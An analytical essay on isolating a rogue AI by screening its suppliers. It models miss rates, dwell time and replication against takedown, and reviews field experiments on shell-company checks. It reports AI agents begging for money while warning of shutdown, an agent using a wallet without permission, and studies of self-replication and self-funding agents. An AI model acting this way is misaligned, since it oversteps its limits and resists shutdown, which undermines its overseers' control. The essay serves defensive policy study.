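# Suppliers who serve a rogue AI without knowing it: screening, detection and sanctions

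## What it means to supply a rogue AI without knowing it

A rogue AI is an AI system that keeps running and acquiring resources against the wishes of the people responsible for it. It has to run on somebody's machines, and somebody has to pay for them. One proposed response is isolation, which means cutting the system off from the servers, money, hardware and services it needs. Isolation depends on suppliers, meaning anyone whose service keeps an AI running, such as a hosting company, a payment firm, a chip reseller or an account platform. Most suppliers would presumably refuse to serve a rogue AI if they recognised it, but they may not recognise it.

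In a hypothetical but ordinary supply chain, an AI system runs on a handful of rented servers. The account is in the name of a small company with a registration number and a working payment card. The servers are rented out by a reseller, which buys capacity in bulk from a data centre and sells it in smaller lots. The data centre knows the reseller but has never heard of the company. The reseller knows the company as a customer that pays on time, and the card issuer sees regular payments to a hosting firm. None of these suppliers has a record showing that an AI controls the account, and they have little reason to look while the bills are being paid.

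Servers are only part of what such a system would have to buy.

| What the AI needs | Who sells it | What the seller ordinarily sees |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Hosting companies, cloud providers, their resellers | Billing details, hours and type of machine |
| Money | Banks, card and payment firms, cryptocurrency exchanges | Account holder's name, transactions |
| Accounts | Email services, software platforms, freelance marketplaces | Login details, activity on the platform |
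| Connectivity | Internet providers, domain registrars | Registration details, volume of traffic |
| Hardware | Chip makers, distributors, resellers | Buyer's name, delivery address |

RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) tests whether a model could copy itself. It divides the task into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) away from its developer, copying onto new computers, and staying there for long periods. Suppliers have a part in all of these except the theft of the weights. The UK AI Security Institute found that models were good at navigating compute providers' interfaces and bad at keeping their access. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are out of date. But the distinction between opening an account and keeping it is still useful, because a supplier has a separate chance to notice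 something at each stage.

### Identity, ownership and resale

In know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a business identifies a customer, verifies the customer's identity and watches for changes in risk. The checks come from finance, where they were meant to combat money laundering and terrorist financing (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). Several proposals would extend them to cloud computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which a provider would verify the customer's identity, beneficial ownership, key personnel and stated purpose.

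The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately controls or profits from a company, and may not be the director on the register. A shell customer is a company or account that hides who really uses and controls the service. A registration document proves that a company exists but doesn't show who runs it. This question is stranger with a rogue AI than in banking, because there may be no person behind the company, or only one who lent a name and asked nothing further. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) complains that existing customer identification duties "identify the human and say nothing about the AI agent". A firm can identify its customer correctly and still not know whether the customer authorised the agent, or whether the agent now using the service is the one the customer set up.

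Resale creates another gap in what suppliers know. Each seller checks only its own customer, so a data centre can vet a reseller thoroughly without learning who buys from it. Billing and usage records do not close this gap by themselves, because each provider holds only its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies this as the main limitation of such data.

### Checks at sign-up and monitoring afterwards

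A check at sign-up happens once, before the service starts, and relies mostly on documents. Its failures are measured by the miss rate, the share of bad customers it lets through. Monitoring relies on what the customer does later, and the natural measure of its failures is dwell time, or how long a bad customer keeps the service before the supplier cuts it off. Both methods can also produce false positives, legitimate customers whom the supplier wrongly flags or refuses.

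Hosts could learn a fair amount about what their customers are doing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers can secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers say and enforce rules, for example by disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. Providers already hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. The paper argues that they could probably use these data to tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, and how much computing the work consumes. They could not learn finer details, such as which data went into training, without access to the customer's code and data. A host might well notice that a supposed bookkeeping firm is running a large model day and night, but it could not tell from the same data whether the model is answering clients' questions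 or earning money to keep itself running.

Monitoring also depends on which records a firm keeps and for how long. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes full KYC from a weaker, more common arrangement in which a platform authenticates the account and can trace requests back to it. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's Vertex AI keeps them for 90 days on its standard tier and 60 days on a tier for certain powerful models. An investigator who first hears of a suspicious customer in that customer's fifth month would find the earliest logs gone, however thoroughly the firm checked the customer's identity at sign-up.

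### Unwitting, negligent and willing suppliers

Suppliers can serve a rogue AI for different reasons, and which remedy could help depends largely on the reason. An unwitting supplier took reasonable care and was still deceived. A negligent supplier would have found out by making the checks a reasonable firm would make. A willing supplier knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, and serves the customer anyway. Courts have their own tests of knowledge, which do not match these categories exactly. Four cases do not fit the definitions cleanly.

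A host that asks for identity papers, checks them properly and is fooled by a good forgery is unwitting. But it loses that status, despite its careful first check, if the card issuer reports fraud on the account a week later and the host does nothing for a month.

Whether a host that asks for only an email address is negligent depends partly on what it sells. An email address may be enough for a small website, but it is plainly too little for a rack of AI chips. The definition also depends on whether reasonable checks would have revealed the truth, and a shell customer with genuine papers and a living director might have passed them all. A host that skipped checks its customer would have passed was careless, but its carelessness changed nothing, so strictly it fits neither definition. It seems right to count this host as negligent when assigning blame. But in estimates of what better screening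 would achieve, it belongs with the unwitting, because assuming that screening would fix every email-only host overstates the gain.

A reseller that never asks who the end user is may be negligent or willing. It is negligent if the question never occurred to it, as might happen at a small firm, and willing if its staff avoid asking because they suspect the answer. The two look the same from outside, so telling them apart tends to require internal evidence, such as messages between staff or warnings the firm had already received. The data centre behind the reseller should be judged separately. It is unwitting if it asked about downstream customers and took reasonable steps to check the answer, but the reseller deceived it.

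A host that leaves abuse reports unread can change category over time. It may be unwitting before any report arrives. It is negligent once it has received reports that a reasonable firm would read, and willing if its managers have decided not to read them for fear of losing customers. Companies that sell bulletproof hosting make the same decision openly, by promising to ignore abuse complaints. An outside researcher who sends a complaint and gets no reply usually cannot tell whether the host is negligent or willing, which is a reason to be cautious about any figure for how many suppliers of each kind there are.

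### An agent that pays its own way

How much any of this matters depends on how far an AI could provide for itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the most explicit account. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

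- operational independence: it works without real-time human oversight;
- resource autonomy: it obtains and spends what it needs without a fixed human sponsor;
- persistence: it can move or copy itself, so that no single actor can easily shut it down;
- adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

Such an agent is not necessarily rogue. Qu and colleagues assume that it pursues goals a developer gave it, and the developer may be happy to let it run. But a rogue AI would have the same bills and therefore the same suppliers.

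They describe four levels on the way there. A Level 1 agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts and computing, and the sponsor can end it by stopping the process or revoking its credentials. A Level 2 agent controls its own funds and covers its own costs. The condition is

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the revenue it can expect over some period, say a week, and the costs are those of running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. A Level 3 agent can also set up copies of itself on new machines and carry on from there. At Level 4 it can revise its own strategies, tools and code as well, test the changes and put them into use, and its operation no longer depends on what its developer intends.

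Level 2 matters most for suppliers. An agent at this level depends on one particular host, or on one account tied to a verified identity. A single supplier who notices can therefore disable the agent by closing that host or account, however much money the agent has. From Level 3 onwards, each host is replaceable, so stopping the agent requires taking down copies faster than it can replicate.

A rogue AI may pay its suppliers only small sums. Qu and colleagues cite one system that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or less than $9,000 a year. Heim and colleagues designed their oversight scheme for customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, because they were concerned with the most advanced AI. Rules with a threshold that high would not cover a small agent that is only keeping itself running, though they might cover a copy of a very large model.

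Qu and colleagues think that firm control by cloud providers, platforms and governments could not prevent such agents altogether. They write that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and jurisdictions and hold its funds outside any one institution. This is an argument about what is possible, and they don't estimate how many suppliers would have to fail. Their condition for Level 3 also seems to leave room for control to eliminate a line of copies, which dies out if hosts remove copies faster than new ones start. Reducing prevalence matters too, because three such agents are much easier to manage than thirty thousand.

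### Whether any such agent exists

No AI agent is publicly known to have sustained itself like this. Qu and colleagues acknowledged this in April 2026 and attributed it mainly to agents being unable to reliably earn more than they cost. One of their figures, a 2.5% success rate on complete freelance projects, comes from 2025 and is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Partial versions exist, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, but most depend on a single source of income, typically a novelty coin.

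Reports from the following months contain near misses but no counterexample. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, September 2026) describes AI agents that wrote to people begging for $20 and warned that they would otherwise face shutdown, which suggests they had not broken even. The closest design is probably the one in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026), in which file-sharing servers rent and pay for their own successors. These servers follow fixed rules and use no language model. In one simulation, a fleet that started with €10,000 grew to 33 servers, and the last expired on day 153. A second run kept roughly 40 to 80 servers going for 510 simulated days, but it relied on invented income set at ten times the rent, and the test network lost about half of that income. The fleet could replicate only through one hosting marketplace,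 which the paper lists as a weakness and which is the same choke point as at Level 2.

News coverage uses "rogue" more loosely. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reported that an internal OpenAI research model used a wallet without permission while updating a trading app. The tokens were test currency of little real value, and the model spent them on its task, not its own upkeep. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute saw no agents try to copy themselves unprompted in its tests, although the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

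An AI might also do without suppliers. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, warn that small models may soon be able to spread across hijacked household devices, with no central point to shut off. In their simplified tests, GLM-5.2, a larger open model, completed the whole process, while small models completed only single steps. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports an objection from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, that the experimenters had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. The owner of a hijacked television box has sold nothing, so no customer check applies. The largest models still have a supplier, because they have to run in data centres.

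### Screening or sanctions

The central question is whether better screening would leave fewer weak links than punishing willing suppliers would. Qu and colleagues lean towards prevention, such as watching for unusual patterns of automated purchasing, but would also keep liability for people who materially enable a rogue AI. Better screening mainly affects negligent suppliers. It helps an unwitting supplier only if the new check catches something the old one missed, and it does not stop a firm that would accept the customer regardless. Sanctions affect willing suppliers and may scare some negligent ones into checking more carefully, but they cannot deter a firm that was honestly deceived by convincing documents.

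So the answer depends on how the weak links divide among the three kinds and on how many of them an AI needs. One supplier's failure can undo the isolation that all the others' refusals would have achieved. Reforming nine in ten negligent hosts may achieve little if one willing host with enough capacity stays open, and closing every willing host may not help much if the negligent ones don't change.

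## How one careless supplier among many affects isolation: a simple model

Economists have long studied goods that fail when one person doesn't do their part. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, started from public goods, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they helped to provide them. The usual assumption was that the community gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer pointed out that some goods have a weakest-link structure, where the community gets only the smallest contribution:

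X = min(x₁, x₂, …, x_I)

Here x₁ is what the first member contributes, I is the number of members, and X is what everybody gets. If each member looks after one link of a chain, any one of them can make the whole chain weak. Under the opposite rule, which Hirshleifer called best-shot, everybody gets the largest single contribution, because one success is enough.

Isolation looks like a weakest-link good, meaning that the least careful supplier determines the outcome. If 199 hosts refuse a rogue AI and one accepts it, the AI has a server. For the AI, the same situation is best-shot, since it needs only one host to accept it.

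Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies the idea to computer systems whose reliability depends on many people's efforts. Each agent weighs the value it gets from a working system against the cost of its own effort. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by trying harder than the least careful agent, so the others reduce their effort to that level. The agent with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the reliability of the whole system. A host pays for its own checks but would bear little of the harm a rogue AI might do, so its ratio is probably low.

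Hirshleifer was more hopeful, arguing that people shirk less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions simply add up. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong experimental support for this. But the players contributed in turn, so later players could respond to earlier ones. A host can't see how carefully its competitors check, and may reasonably suspect that one of them is less careful, in which case its own care would achieve nothing.

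Varian also proposed a legal rule to make everyone careful. Under this negligence rule, a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay. Strict liability, under which a party pays for a failure however careful it was, doesn't work here because a weakest-link system needs effort from everybody, and a party that expects full compensation has no reason to make an effort.

The model fits isolation less well in how it treats the number of agents. In Varian's version, adding agents makes the system less reliable because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort unusually burdensome. If all the agents are identical, their number makes no difference. In screening, the number of suppliers matters even when all are equally careful, because even a good check sometimes misses. Two hundred equally careful hosts give a rogue AI ten times as many chances as twenty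 do.

### The chance that at least one supplier accepts

Suppose each supplier has the same miss rate, m. One supplier refuses a bad customer with probability 1 − m. If the suppliers decide independently, all n of them refuse with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

The miss rates, dwell times and server counts in these examples are illustrative. If each supplier has a miss rate of 5%, a rogue AI that tries 20 suppliers has about a 64% chance of finding one that accepts it. If it tries 200, the chance is 99.996%. To keep the chance to 5% across 200 suppliers, each would have to miss only about one bad customer in 3,900, which seems unrealistic for any check that relies on documents.

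Real suppliers have different miss rates, so the full version of the model multiplies their separate chances of refusing to get the chance that they all refuse. If 199 hosts never miss and the last one has a miss rate of 30%, the AI has a 30% chance of getting access. A willing supplier has a miss rate of 100%, so a single one makes access certain.

The model's pessimistic result applies to one kind of good at a time, such as servers or payment services. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes strong customer checks, or proof that the customer is human, at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance marketplaces. If the AI needs something from each of these markets, its chance of getting everything is the product of its chances in each one. Suppose it can choose among 200 hosts but only five payment firms, and each supplier has a 5% chance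 of failing to detect it. It will almost certainly find a host that will serve it, but its chance of finding such a payment firm is about 23%, so its chance of getting both is also about 23%. Markets with few suppliers are therefore good places to concentrate checks, provided the AI has no substitute for what they sell.

### Whether suppliers fail independently

The formula assumes that one host's refusal reveals nothing about the next host's decision. Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, used the same formula for borrowers who try another bank after one turns them down. If 20 banks each judge borrowers correctly 90% of the time, a bad borrower who keeps trying has an 88% chance of getting a loan. Shaffer calculated that a single check shared by all 20 banks that was right only 53% of the time would produce the same rate of loan losses. This comparison makes the shared check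 look better than it is, because the check would also turn away 47% of the good borrowers.

If every host bought its identity checks from one vendor and followed the result, the chance of a bad customer getting in anywhere would be 5%, whether there were 20 hosts or 200. With 200 hosts, separate checks would admit the customer to about ten. The shared check would admit it to none 95% of the time and to all 200 the rest of the time, so it has the same average but a much worse worst case. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, point out more generally that a widely shared algorithm is open to correlated failures even if it is more accurate case by case.

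Hiring data offer a test of how much sharing a vendor matters. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about four million job applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened for 156 employers. The same people were rejected repeatedly more often than chance would predict, even though very few applicants were screened by the same model at two employers. In a simulation using the vendor's real models, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If rejections were independent, they would have needed 10. The researchers also analysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which probably shared few vendors. Rejections in that experiment closely matched what independence would predict.

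If hosts' checks overlapped as much as those hiring models did, 200 hosts would give a rogue AI roughly the same chance of being accepted as 80 independent hosts. This is a crude conversion between very different markets. The chance of at least one acceptance would still be about 98%, so a moderate overlap would do little to isolate the AI. With 20 hosts, the overlap would matter more, cutting the chance from 64% to about 34%.

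Shaffer's own data are consistent with this. Among nearly 3,000 American banks in 1990, those in cities with more banks wrote off a larger share of their commercial loans. Shaffer found no significant effect for consumer loans, where lenders commonly use the same credit bureaus, but acknowledges that other differences between the two markets could explain the contrast.

A shared blocklist creates a different kind of dependence, because one supplier's refusal can warn the rest. Suppose each refusal has a probability b of putting the customer on a list that every other supplier obeys. However many suppliers there are, the customer's chance of being accepted before it is listed can't exceed

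m / (m + b(1 − m))

If each host has a 5% miss rate and only one refusal in ten leads to a listing, a rogue AI has about a 34% chance of being accepted by a host before it is listed, compared with near certainty across 200 hosts that screen independently. The list helps only to the extent that hosts can recognise the same customer when it applies again. It also makes false positives more harmful, because a legitimate customer listed by mistake is refused by every host.

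The cost of applying also limits the number of attempts. At a 5% miss rate the AI needs an average of 20 applications for each acceptance, and at 2.5% it needs 40. Shaffer expects rejected borrowers to give up eventually because of this cost. In the break-even condition that Qu and colleagues set out for a self-funding agent, the wasted applications would count towards the cost of failed attempts. So a check that is bound to fail at some supplier can still help by making each success expensive, unless applications are nearly free.

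### How many servers the AI holds

The chance of getting in anywhere is often the wrong thing to measure, because an acceptance means little if the host closes the account the next morning. There is an exception for extremely dangerous models. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers it very likely that a model capable of catastrophe could run on a single unmonitored cluster of computers, and one acceptance could then be a disaster. For a smaller system that has to earn money or spread, the number of servers it holds at any time matters more. That is roughly

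servers held = applications per day × miss rate × dwell time

If the AI makes ten applications a day and the miss rate is 30%, it gains an average of three servers a day. With a dwell time of 30 days, it keeps each server for 30 days, so it holds an average of 90 at once.

This is an instance of Little's law, a result from the study of queues. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. Arrivals don't have to be regular, so the formula holds even if the AI applies at an uneven pace, as long as the averages are right.

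Halving the miss rate reduces the total from 90 to 45, while cutting dwell time to three days instead reduces it to 9. The second reduction is larger because dwell time was cut tenfold and the miss rate only twofold. A tenfold cut in the miss rate, to 3%, would also give 9. The case for working on dwell time therefore depends on a tenfold improvement being easier to achieve there. That seems plausible where hosts leave complaints unread for weeks, but it would have to be measured.

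The average can also hide a few very slow hosts. Suppose nine in ten of the hosts that accept the AI close its account after three days, and the tenth takes 273 days. The average is still 30 days and the total is still 90 servers, but about 82 of them are with the slow hosts. A survey that reported the median dwell time would give three days and miss the hosts that hold most of the servers. Getting the slow hosts down to three days would leave the AI with 9 servers, while even if the fast hosts closed accounts immediately, that would remove only about 8 of the 90.

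Work on phishing, in which criminals set up fake bank websites to steal passwords, shows that outsiders can measure dwell time. In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) compared removal times with the number of visitors to such sites and concluded that removal helped but was too slow. According to a post about later work by the same pair, *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, specialist removal companies thought they got sites taken down within hours, but the measured average was a few days, partly because the companies did not share their lists of sites. When a company learned of a site only after someone else found it, the site survived about two days longer on average (CircleID, 2008). In the example above, two extra days would mean six more servers. Sharing information can therefore shorten dwell time as well as lower the miss rate.

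Dwell time also affects whether applying is worthwhile. If a server earns the AI $2 a day after rent, an application with a 30% chance of success and a 30-day stay brings in $18 on average. With a three-day stay, it brings in $1.80. A modest cost per application would stop the AI if stays lasted three days, but not if they lasted 30.

### Replication against takedown

So far the number of applications has been fixed, as if an outside sponsor paid for ten a day regardless of how many servers were running. A self-funding AI would have more money for applications when it had more servers, and less when it had fewer. Qu and colleagues state the condition for such a line of copies to persist as

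λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where the first term is the rate at which new copies start and the second is the rate at which others shut them down. Suppose each server pays for r applications a day. It then produces r × m new servers a day, and hosts close it at an average rate of one per dwell time, D. The line grows if

r × m × D > 1

The left-hand side is the average number of successors a server acquires before it is shut down, much like the reproduction number of an infectious disease.

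In the earlier example, 90 servers made ten applications a day, or one per server every nine days. That gives exactly one successor per server, so the fleet only just sustains itself. If better screening halves the miss rate, a sponsored fleet settles at 45 servers, but a self-funding one shrinks to zero.

A more profitable agent is harder to stop. If each server can pay for an application every three days, it acquires three successors on average. Halving the miss rate reduces this to 1.5, so the fleet still grows, although its doubling time lengthens from about 10 days to about 42 if hosts close accounts at a constant rate. Cutting dwell time to three days instead reduces the number of successors to 0.3, and the fleet dies out.

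Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, derive a similar condition by treating AI agents as a biological population. Each successful attempt adds κ agents per existing member, and a fraction μ of the population is lost in each period. If agents work separately, the population grows only when their success rate exceeds μ/κ, regardless of its starting size. If agents pool their efforts, larger groups succeed more often, and there can be a critical size below which the population declines and above which it grows. In one of their examples, with a required success rate of 20%, that size is about 463 agents.

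Suppliers affect this threshold through the rate of loss. If takedown became a quarter faster in that example, the required success rate would rise to 25%, and by Crawley and Tanaka's formula the critical size would rise to about 2,900. The model is heavily simplified. It mainly covers agents that break into computers, assumes that resources never run short, and keeps the loss rate constant even though large populations may be easier to notice. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing population is near the threshold. Their result suggests that keeping a fleet small may be worth more than you would expect from the number of servers removed.

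### Adding willing suppliers

Better screening at ordinary suppliers can't reduce the number of servers that willing suppliers provide. With the original figures, ordinary suppliers provide 90 servers. The table compares shutting down every willing supplier with cutting the miss rate at ordinary suppliers from 30% to 5%.

| Servers held in total | If willing suppliers provide 20 | If willing suppliers provide 200 |
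|---|---|---|
| No change | 110 | 290 |
| Willing suppliers removed | 90 | 90 |
| Miss rate cut to 5% | 35 | 215 |
| Both | 15 | 15 |

The better screening removes 75 servers in either case. It therefore removes more servers than stopping every willing supplier would if those suppliers provide fewer than 75, and removes fewer if they provide more. The comparison depends on the willing suppliers' total capacity rather than their number, so one large willing host could matter more than dozens of small ones.

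These figures assume that customers who lose a willing supplier stop seeking servers, but they may apply to ordinary suppliers instead. With a 30% miss rate and a 30-day dwell time, each extra application per day gives the AI another nine servers. If closing the entire small group of willing suppliers leads the AI to make 12 applications a day instead of 10, it ends up with 108 servers, two fewer than before.

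Suppose instead that closing the large group doubles applications to 20 a day. Ordinary suppliers then provide 180 servers, so sanctions cut the total from 290 to 180 instead of to 90. If the miss rate were already 5%, the same 20 applications would yield only 30 servers. On these numbers, sanctions alone remove 110 servers and screening alone removes 75, but together they remove 260, because suppliers with good screening reject most of the displaced customers' applications.

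Displacement can also move customers from ordinary hosts to willing ones. When the miss rate falls from 30% to 5%, ordinary hosts refuse an extra 2.5 applications a day. If willing hosts took all of those customers for 30 days each, they would provide 75 more servers and cancel the whole gain. But they would need spare capacity, and they would probably have filled it already, because ordinary hosts were refusing seven applications a day before the miss rate fell.

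Shaffer's banking model is the closest thing to a theory of this movement. Each round of rejections leaves a worse pool of applicants, and the next bank can't tell who has already been refused. If checks are right 90% of the time and there are 999 good applicants for every bad one, the ratio falls to 111 to one among those rejected once, and about 12 to one among those rejected twice. A new bank gets applications from everyone the others have turned away. In Shaffer's data for 1986 to 1995, American banks in their third to sixth years wrote off loans at about twice the rate of mature banks, although inexperience may account for some of that. A new hosting company might likewise receive an unusually large share of customers whom others had refused or shut down.

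### What would have to be measured

Field experiments have used test applications to measure the miss rate, but the results need to be broken down by kind of supplier. Sending the same test customer to several suppliers would also show whether their decisions are independent, using Bommasani and colleagues' comparison of observed rejections with those expected by chance. The false positive rate matters just as much in deciding whether a stricter check is worthwhile. If hosts together receive 100,000 honest applications and ten bad ones a day, a check that wrongly refuses 1% of the honest ones turns away 1,000 customers a day.

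Dwell time is harder to measure. Records of closed accounts leave out customers who haven't been caught yet, so they understate the average, especially for the slowest suppliers. Estimating it would require following a group of known bad accounts from the day they opened, including those still open when the study ends.

For willing suppliers, the useful figures are how many suitable servers they could provide and how quickly they could add more. Estimating displacement requires data from before and after a supplier closes, showing how many of its customers applied elsewhere, how many were accepted and how long they stayed. The number of applications a rogue AI would make is the least certain quantity, because no such system is known to have supported itself. It depends on what the AI could earn and what each attempt would cost.

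## Field experiments on whether suppliers check their customers

To measure how often a company fails to catch doubtful customers, someone has to apply as one and record what happens, because the company's written policy doesn't show this. Researchers have tested firms that register companies, banks, and firms that make DNA to order in this way. The first two provide the company and bank account that a shell customer needs. The DNA firms are further from the subject, but they show what happens when an industry screens its customers voluntarily.

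### Global Shell Games

In 2010 and 2011 the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed corporate service providers, the firms that register companies for clients, posing as 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted a company and confidentiality, and most asked which identity documents the firm would need. *Global Shell Games*, their paper on the study, reports 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Nearly half the firms were American. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Zimmerman's short summary of the study, gives 7,456 emails and 3,771 firms, a difference too small to affect the results.

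These firms were supposed to meet a standard set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that makes rules against money laundering. The standard requires governments to be able to find out who really owns a company. Findley and colleagues argue that in practice only the firm selling the company can collect this information, because most company registers don't hold it and police powers stop at the border.

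They sorted the results into five outcomes:

- no response;
- refusal;
- non-compliant: the firm offered a company without asking for any identity document;
- partially compliant: the firm asked for identification, but not for a certified copy of a government photo document;
- compliant: the firm asked for a certified copy.

The researchers assigned the wording of the emails at random, so differences between the groups should come from the wording, not the firms. Because the researchers didn't buy any companies, the results show only what firms said they would require. Some firms might have asked for more before completing a sale.

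### Shares of replies and shares of emails

The firms did not demand proper identification in 48% of their replies, and asked for no documents at all in 22%. These are only about 19% and 8.7% of all the emails sent, because roughly six in ten got no answer. BYU's press release, *No ID needed to form shell company, study finds*, presented the 48% as nearly half of all such firms worldwide, which doesn't follow. Even the lower figures aren't strictly shares of firms, since each firm received about two emails on average.

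The more useful figure depends on why firms stayed silent. If they ignored the email because it looked suspicious, their silence was a check that worked. To test this, Findley and colleagues sent the silent firms a harmless message from a different invented person, asking only whether they were still in business and helping customers. In the international sample, 91% of these firms ignored that message too, as did 92% in the American sample. Most of the silence therefore seems to have had little to do with risk.

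The randomly assigned wording provides a second estimate. In the international sample, 45% of firms ignored the plain request and 58% ignored one that suggested terrorist financing, so the terrorism profile accounts for about 13 percentage points of the non-response. This comparison misses firms that ignored the plain request because they found it suspicious, as some may have, since it also stressed confidentiality.

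The 22% is probably the better guide to how carefully a firm checks once it is willing to deal with a stranger, while the 8.7% better reflects what a customer gets from writing to firms without knowing which will answer.

### How many firms a customer has to approach

Findley and colleagues converted the non-compliance rate into what they call a Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of firms a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. The count is one divided by the rate, so a rate of 5% gives a count of 20. The count was 12 in the international sample and 10.9 in the American one.

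The count directly measures how easy it is to find a lax firm, but it is an average, so 12 emails don't guarantee an offer. If firms decide independently, a customer who writes to 12 of them has about a 65% chance of at least one offer, and writing to 50 raises that to about 99%. Software that can send email can write to 50 firms almost as easily as to 12.

The counts for the two samples are similar, but the firms behaved very differently. American firms ignored 77% of the emails, compared with 49% in the international sample. Among firms that replied, 41.5% of the Americans asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified identification.

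### Inattention or willingness

A firm might skip the check because it doesn't know the rule, isn't paying attention, or is happy to serve anyone. Comparing responses to the different emails helps to tell these reasons apart. The table gives results for the international sample, as percentages of emails sent.

| Email | No documents | Uncertified ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
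| Plain request | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Reminder of the rule | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Reminder with penalties | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Offer of extra payment | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |
| Corruption profile | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism profile | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |

Emails that reminded firms of the rule made little difference to how often they offered companies without asking for documents, which suggests that ignorance was not the main problem. It is hard to call a firm unwitting when it makes such an offer in reply to one of these emails. But many countries, including the United States, did not regulate these firms, so some may have had no legal duty to ask.

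When customers offered to pay extra, requests for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%, a statistically significant drop. According to the paper's summary, demand for these documents "fell precipitously", and the paper concludes that a significant proportion of firms can be bribed. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because offers that required no documents also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, although that change could be chance. If many firms were waiting for a bribe, those offers should have become more common. The largest increase was in firms that didn't reply, so some of the missing requests may have come from firms that found the offer suspicious.

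The paper also describes the offer in two ways. In its list of emails, the customer offers a premium "to maintain confidentiality", but in a later passage the customer offers to pay the firm to waive identity documents. Zimmerman uses the first description and reports only that compliance fell. The difference matters because a firm could sell extra confidentiality to a customer it had properly identified.

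Threats of penalties reduced offers of companies without documents only when the enforcer was domestic. Mentioning penalties under the FATF's standards made no significant difference to the share of firms making such offers. In a separate analysis of 1,264 firms, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013), in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, found that firms warned of penalties were less likely to reply and less likely to comply. When emails to American firms instead mentioned the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the national tax authority, offers without documents fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Sharman acknowledges in a later blog post, *Global Shell Games*, that the IRS did not enforce the rule.

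The IRS warning didn't lead American firms to check more customers, however. They asked for certified identification in 0.4% of cases with or without the warning, while the share of inquiries that got no reply rose from 73% to 80%. The warning seems to have made some firms avoid the customer altogether. That still reduces the number of firms that would serve a customer without checking, but it would also turn away legitimate customers.

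The terrorism profile cut offers that required no documents by more than a third in the international sample and by almost half in the American one, which shows that at least some firms were reading the emails. The corruption profile, a consultant on government procurement from a country with a reputation for corruption, had no such effect. Even the terrorism profile raised the international shopping count only from 11.5 emails to 18.5.

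A few replies came from plainly willing suppliers. One American provider told a customer with the terrorism profile that the stated purpose could well be a front for funding terrorism, then quoted a price of at least $5,000 a month. These replies can't show how common such firms are. For most of the other suppliers, indifference fits the results better than ignorance or greed. They didn't check their customers because nobody required them to, which makes them closer to negligent suppliers than to willing ones.

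### Tax havens and rich countries

Findley and colleagues found that untraceable companies were harder to get in tax havens than elsewhere, although governments and campaigners have long treated tax havens as the weak point in the system. The shopping count, or average number of emails needed to get one untraceable company, was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich countries. About 4% of emails to tax havens therefore led to an untraceable company, compared with about 13% of emails to rich countries.

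Among countries where firms received at least 25 emails, eight, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, had no non-compliant firms. This is weak evidence about any single country, because one with the worldwide rate of 8.7% would have about a one in ten chance of a clean record after 25 emails. A good result can also have different causes. Firms in the Cayman Islands often asked for certified documents, while those in Utah, which did well among American states, mostly refused or didn't reply. The result for tax havens as a group is more reliable because it is based on about 500 firms.

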